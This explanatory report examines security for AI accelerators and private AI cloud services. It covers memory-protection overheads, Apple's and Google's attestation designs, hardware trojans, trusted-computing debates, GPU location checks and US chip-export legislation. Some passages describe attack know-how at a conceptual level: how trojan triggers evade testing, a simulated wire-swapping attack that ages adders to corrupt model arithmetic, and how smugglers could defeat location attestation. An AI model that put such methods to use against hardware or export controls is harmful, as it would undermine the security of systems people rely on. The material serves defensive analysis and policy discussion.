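On the larger of two simulated chips, the first three steps reduced running time by 20.5% and energy by 24%. The fourth reduced the remaining time by 9.1% and the remaining energy by 13.8%, for total reductions of about 28% and 34%. On the smaller chip, the total reductions were about 20% and 30%.

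These savings would be smaller against a well-tuned chip. The baseline had the same protections, but its schedule was barely optimised and it used 64-byte authentication blocks. Better scheduling would speed up an unprotected chip too. The energy saved on fake requests is stronger evidence for choosing everything together, since an unprotected chip sends no fake requests.

Banerjee and colleagues calculated the energy from published figures for each operation rather than measuring it on a chip. Their larger chip could encrypt only 6.4 GB/s, over a thousand times less than the 8 TB/s of a fast data-centre accelerator. The method should still be useful at higher speeds, but the savings could be very different.

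### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | Overhead | Evidence | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption, tags and an integrity tree | 21–22% more time | Simulation | Someone who reads, changes or replays outside memory |
| The same with 512-byte blocks and no tree | 4.3% more time | Simulation | Same as above |
| One tag per layer or model (SeDA) | Under 1% more time | Simulation | Same as above, but its pads are weak |
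| Error-correcting code on GDDR6 | 6% of memory, up to 10% slower | Product | None, though it blocks weaker Rowhammer attacks |
| CHERI-SIMT | 1.6% more time, 18% more logic | FPGA | A program that reaches outside its own data |
| CapChecker | 1.4% more time, about 15% more area | Simulation | A task that uses the accelerator to reach other memory |
| GPUArmor | 8% more time | Simulation | Someone exploiting memory bugs in honest programs |
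| GPU confidential computing, inference | Under 1% to 39% less throughput | Product | A hostile host, or someone tapping PCIe |
| GPU confidential computing, training on eight B200s | 11–24% more time | Product | Same as above, or someone tapping NVLink |
| Masking with threshold implementation | 5.5 times the energy, 64% more area | Research chip | Someone measuring power or radiation |
| Basic oblivious RAM | 200 memory accesses per read | Calculation | Someone watching memory addresses |

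Only the first three rows can be compared directly, because they come from the same simulator. The two rows for confidential computing use different measures. A 39% loss of throughput means the same work takes 64% longer. Masking's energy figure covers only the accelerator and can't be converted into a slowdown.

Low overhead is also no reason to choose one mechanism over another that stops a different attacker. CHERI-SIMT's overhead is only 1.6%, for example, but it doesn't protect against someone reading the PCIe bus.

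A simulation of the GPU's circuits alone would have missed most of the 39% loss, which came from the way SGLang waited for a copy to finish. The memory-protection designs with overheads under 1% have not yet run with a real driver, a real host and software written for unprotected chips, so their overhead could well be higher in a product.

Many accelerators will need several of these mechanisms, and adding up their percentages would be an unreliable way to estimate the total. Authentication tags and fake requests use the same memory bandwidth, so together they could slow a chip more than their separate figures suggest. They could also slow it less if the chip fetches useful data in place of the fake requests, as in Obsidian.

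## Who can check and control protection that is built into a chip?

Buyers can measure how much a protection slows a chip, but few can check that the protection works. They rely on a signed report from the chip, and attackers have forged such reports on Intel processors. Apple and Google have each built a cloud service for private AI requests that is meant to give users better evidence, and Apple lets outsiders inspect more of its service than Google does.

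### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Some requests to Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones and Macs, need a larger model than the device can run. Apple sends them to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which at first ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the service:

- *Stateless computation*: PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
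- *Enforceable guarantees*: technical limits uphold the promises, without relying on outside parts such as load balancers.
- *No privileged runtime access*: Apple's staff can't get around the protections, even during an outage.
- *Non-targetability*: an attacker can't go after one person's data without trying to break into the whole system.
- *Verifiable transparency*: researchers can check the software, and can also check that the servers run the same software.

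The chip, the operating system and a public log work together to enforce these:

1. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor whose keys can't be copied out. At startup it loads a list of permitted code, which Apple has signed for that particular server. Nobody can add to the list while the server runs.
2. Apple records a measurement of each software release in a public log that allows additions but no undetected deletions.
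3. The user's device encrypts the request for a small group of servers, and only if their attested measurements match a release in the log.
4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. The Secure Enclave also picks new storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

The operating system has no remote shell and no general logging, so an engineer has no tool for looking at a request.

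Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude attackers who tamper with the memory bus, but Apple's includes someone with physical access and the skill to compromise a server. To limit what that person gains, PCC uses a relay run by another company to hide the user's network address, and its load balancer picks servers without information about who sent the request. Someone who compromised one server would get a small, random share of requests and couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

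Researchers can download the program files for every production release, some of the source code, and the unencrypted firmware of the Secure Enclave. They can also run a simulated server on a Mac, but they can't inspect the chip's circuits. Apple photographs the hardware components at high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) shows that the accounting firm Ernst & Young has also examined Apple's controls over this process. The audit covers Apple's procedures, so users still have to trust Apple's account of what the silicon does.

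If Apple releases software that copies users' data, the log forces it to leave public evidence, but it doesn't prevent the release, and the program files can appear up to 90 days after the log entry. The log also can't reveal a flaw that every genuine copy shares. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple paid the researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding such a flaw. A mistake in the startup checks let him write files with the system's highest privileges and send data connected with AI requests to his own machine. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers rewards for this kind of flaw, so the case supports inviting outside researchers as well as warning that secure boot can fail.

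In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors using TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that make attestation harder to forge. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and the most sensitive components need attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would therefore still need to defeat the second root of trust. Apple also promises to publish all the program files, which may be hardest for NVIDIA's firmware because NVIDIA's confidential computing has been so closed. The service was still a preview in July, according to InfoQ (2026), and Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections.

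### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent runs its Gemini models on TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with no shell access and a root of trust based on Titan. Google says the platform gives protection comparable to a TEE's. The servers that pass requests to the TPUs run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

Private AI Compute differs from PCC mainly in who checks the attestation. A phone using Private AI Compute encrypts its request with a public key built into the app or its settings. A Google key store holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a valid token. Another internal Google system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google's check.

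Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They found several flaws, including a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, which they considered hard to exploit. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data by issuing false tokens. They considered some such power unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that processes readable data could add a hidden way for that data to leave.

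The audit excluded the SEV-SNP platform, so it could not have found a flaw such as Fabricked, which AMD started patching later that month. The auditors had no direct access to some internal systems. Google crashed the programs during a shared-screen session to show that a crash would not save users' data to a file. Anderson and colleagues also couldn't confirm that only the three programs Google named handle raw user data.

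| Service | Accelerator | Who checks the server | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's servers | Apple's own chips | The user's device, against a public log | Program files for every release and some source code |
| PCC on Google Cloud | NVIDIA GPUs | The user's device, which accepts only software Apple has approved | Program files, as Apple has promised |
| Private AI Compute | Google TPUs | Google's internal systems | Fingerprints of program files and an audit summary |

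A fingerprint shows whether a program has changed, but people need the program itself to tell what it does. Google promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

### Open designs and mathematical proof

Neither company publishes the circuits of the chips it designs for these services. Two projects publish the circuits of a root of trust, in line with the open-design principle of 1975. OpenTitan, which Google announced in 2019 and the Cambridge non-profit lowRISC manages, is a design for a complete security chip. The chipmaker Nuvoton began producing one in 2025. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a smaller block that a chipmaker puts inside its own processor or accelerator. It holds the device's identity key and measures the firmware at startup.

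Caliptra is the more likely of the two to end up inside accelerators, since it was made for that purpose and its founders all design accelerators. But the H100 has NVIDIA's own closed root of trust, and Private AI Compute uses Titan, a proprietary chip whose design inspired OpenTitan. An accelerator that included Caliptra would still contain a lot of other hardware and firmware that is closed.

Engineers can also prove that a small open block obeys certain rules. In *formal verification*, an engineer writes a rule such as "the device key never reaches the output wires while debugging is on". A program then treats the circuit as a set of logical formulas and searches for a sequence of inputs that would break the rule. If it can show that none exists, the rule holds for every input, which ordinary testing could not establish.

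Proving that a circuit follows its rules quickly gets harder as the circuit grows, because each stored bit doubles the number of possible states. A block with only 100 stored bits has up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Tools avoid checking the states one by one, but proving much about a whole GPU remains out of reach. An engineer can also forget to write down the rule that matters. Finally, the proof applies to the design file, not to the chip that someone else makes from it for the customer.

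### Hidden circuits

A foundry or a seller of ready-made design blocks could exploit that gap by adding a hardware trojan. A typical trojan has a *trigger*, which activates it when a rare event occurs, and a *payload*, which does the damage, for example by switching off an access check.

If the trigger compares incoming data with one secret 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try them all. The trigger could also require several values in a row, or count clock cycles until the chip has been in use for months. Factory tests check the designers' circuits for manufacturing faults, and the extra circuit doesn't disturb those circuits until the trigger fires.

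Designers can search a purchased block for wires that almost never change during simulation, or trace where secret data could flow. These checks work less well if the supplier hides the block's internals. After manufacture, engineers can compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a chip known to be clean. But normal variation between chips may hide a small trojan, and if the foundry altered every chip, there is no clean one to compare with.

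Photographing the circuit is more reliable. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared electron-microscope images of four chips with design files in which they had made small changes. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and today's accelerators have much smaller features. The method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can only check samples.

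Some sabotage works without a trigger or an extra circuit. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated an attack on the adders inside an accelerator's multipliers. Each adder sums three bits, and changing the order of its inputs affects how it wears but not the answer, because some transistors age faster while their input is 0. The attacker swaps input wires so that the transistors on the slowest paths spend more time under stress. After some years, results on those paths arrive too late for the clock, causing arithmetic errors.

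After four simulated years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for convolutional networks and 14% for transformers, the type behind most language models. A new chip would pass every functional test, as well as a formal proof that the adder computes the right sum, because swapping the wires does not change the sum. Comparing images of the chip with the design could reveal the swap if the foundry made it, but not if the supplier of the block did, because the design itself would then contain the swap.

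Nobody has made such a chip, and the attack ruins answers without stealing anything. The attack still shows why open designs and proofs don't remove the need to trust a manufacturer. Requiring attestation from two independent companies, as Apple does on Google Cloud, is a more practical response to trojans in a root of trust, since an attacker would have to compromise both suppliers. It doesn't protect against a trojan in the arithmetic units, which need access to the data.

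### Whose rules the chip enforces

Even a flawless root of trust enforces only the rules that its key holders sign. Secure boot can keep an intruder's firmware off a hospital's server, but the same circuit can also stop the hospital from installing software that the chipmaker hasn't approved, or let a government decide where the chip may run.

People have argued about this since the early 2000s, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies promoted *trusted computing* for PCs. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, were prominent critics. Stallman called it "treacherous computing". They worried that attestation lets a distant company refuse to deal with any computer whose software it dislikes. A software maker could lock documents to its own program so that customers couldn't switch to a competitor's, and a film studio could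 dictate how people play films they have bought. The owner couldn't override any of this, because the chip hides its keys from the owner too. The Ultra HD Blu-ray discs that required SGX support the critics' concern to some extent.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called *owner override*. It would let the owner, but not an intruder's software, make the computer send any attestation the owner chose. People would keep the protection against malicious software, and companies could no longer use attestation to control their customers.

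Owner override makes sense for a laptop, but it would defeat the purpose of confidential computing in the cloud. A hospital that rents a GPU needs to know that the GPU's owner can't lie about it. The critics therefore have a strong case when the user owns the device, but a much weaker one when the user is worried about the owner.

Designers can at least avoid giving one party all the control. Caliptra can require two signatures on its firmware, one from the chipmaker and one from the owner of the machine, so neither can replace the firmware alone. An owner could then refuse an update that added a restriction, but not one that was already there when the chip was sold.

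### Chips that report where they are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of these chips. Supporters of location checks argue that officials can't enforce export rules if they lose track of chips that leave the country.

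A GPU could prove roughly where it is without satellite navigation:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the GPU a random number.
2. The GPU signs the number with a key that never leaves the chip and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time, t, between sending and receiving.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the GPU's distance d from the server must satisfy

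d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the GPU within 1,500 km. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be close. The reverse isn't true, because a slow reply may only mean a slow network.

The scheme fails if smugglers extract the key, because another computer near the server could then answer for the missing GPU. Smugglers have unlimited physical access to the chip, and cheap equipment defeated Intel's attestation under the same condition. They could also just keep the GPU offline. Officials would infer from the lack of a response that something was wrong, but the GPU would keep working unless the chip also had a way to shut itself down.

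Limits on use are harder still to enforce. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that someone who controls the host can reset or forge a GPU's activity counters. They tested a way to estimate use without trusting the GPU. An inspector's computer sends the GPU puzzles, such as two random matrices to multiply, and times the answers. If the GPU must solve at least λ puzzles per second, the average time per puzzle has to be at most 1/λ seconds. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer.

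Monfared and colleagues present these timings as rough indicators, not proof. The puzzles also use power and computing time, and they show how busy a GPU is but not whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

NVIDIA has publicly opposed putting such controls into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch or backdoor is a weakness that criminals and hostile states would eventually exploit. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US scheme of the 1990s that would have given the government access to encrypted phone calls. Researchers found flaws in that scheme. Reber did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to install.

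This is convincing for remote shutdown, because whoever stole the signing key could disable a great many GPUs at once. It is less convincing for location checks. Signing a random number requires little more than the attestation hardware that NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have, and an attacker who abused the check would learn a chip's location but couldn't stop the chip or read its data.

### The Chip Security Act

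Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on exported AI chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and that this version does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. The committee's text is looser than the location verification mandate that supporters often describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could move smuggled chips before an inspection it knew was coming.

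The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

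NVIDIA's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that customers outside the US who rent out its GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for government audits. Reber had earlier defended such monitoring as a customer's choice.

By 4 December 2026 the bill had not become law, but its chances had improved. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The measure would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

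The committee's version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible when the Act becomes law. Designing and manufacturing a new accelerator usually takes longer than that, so companies would at first have to comply through software, firmware or inspections. Software running on a smuggler's own server is the easiest kind of check to falsify, unless the GPU itself signs the answers.
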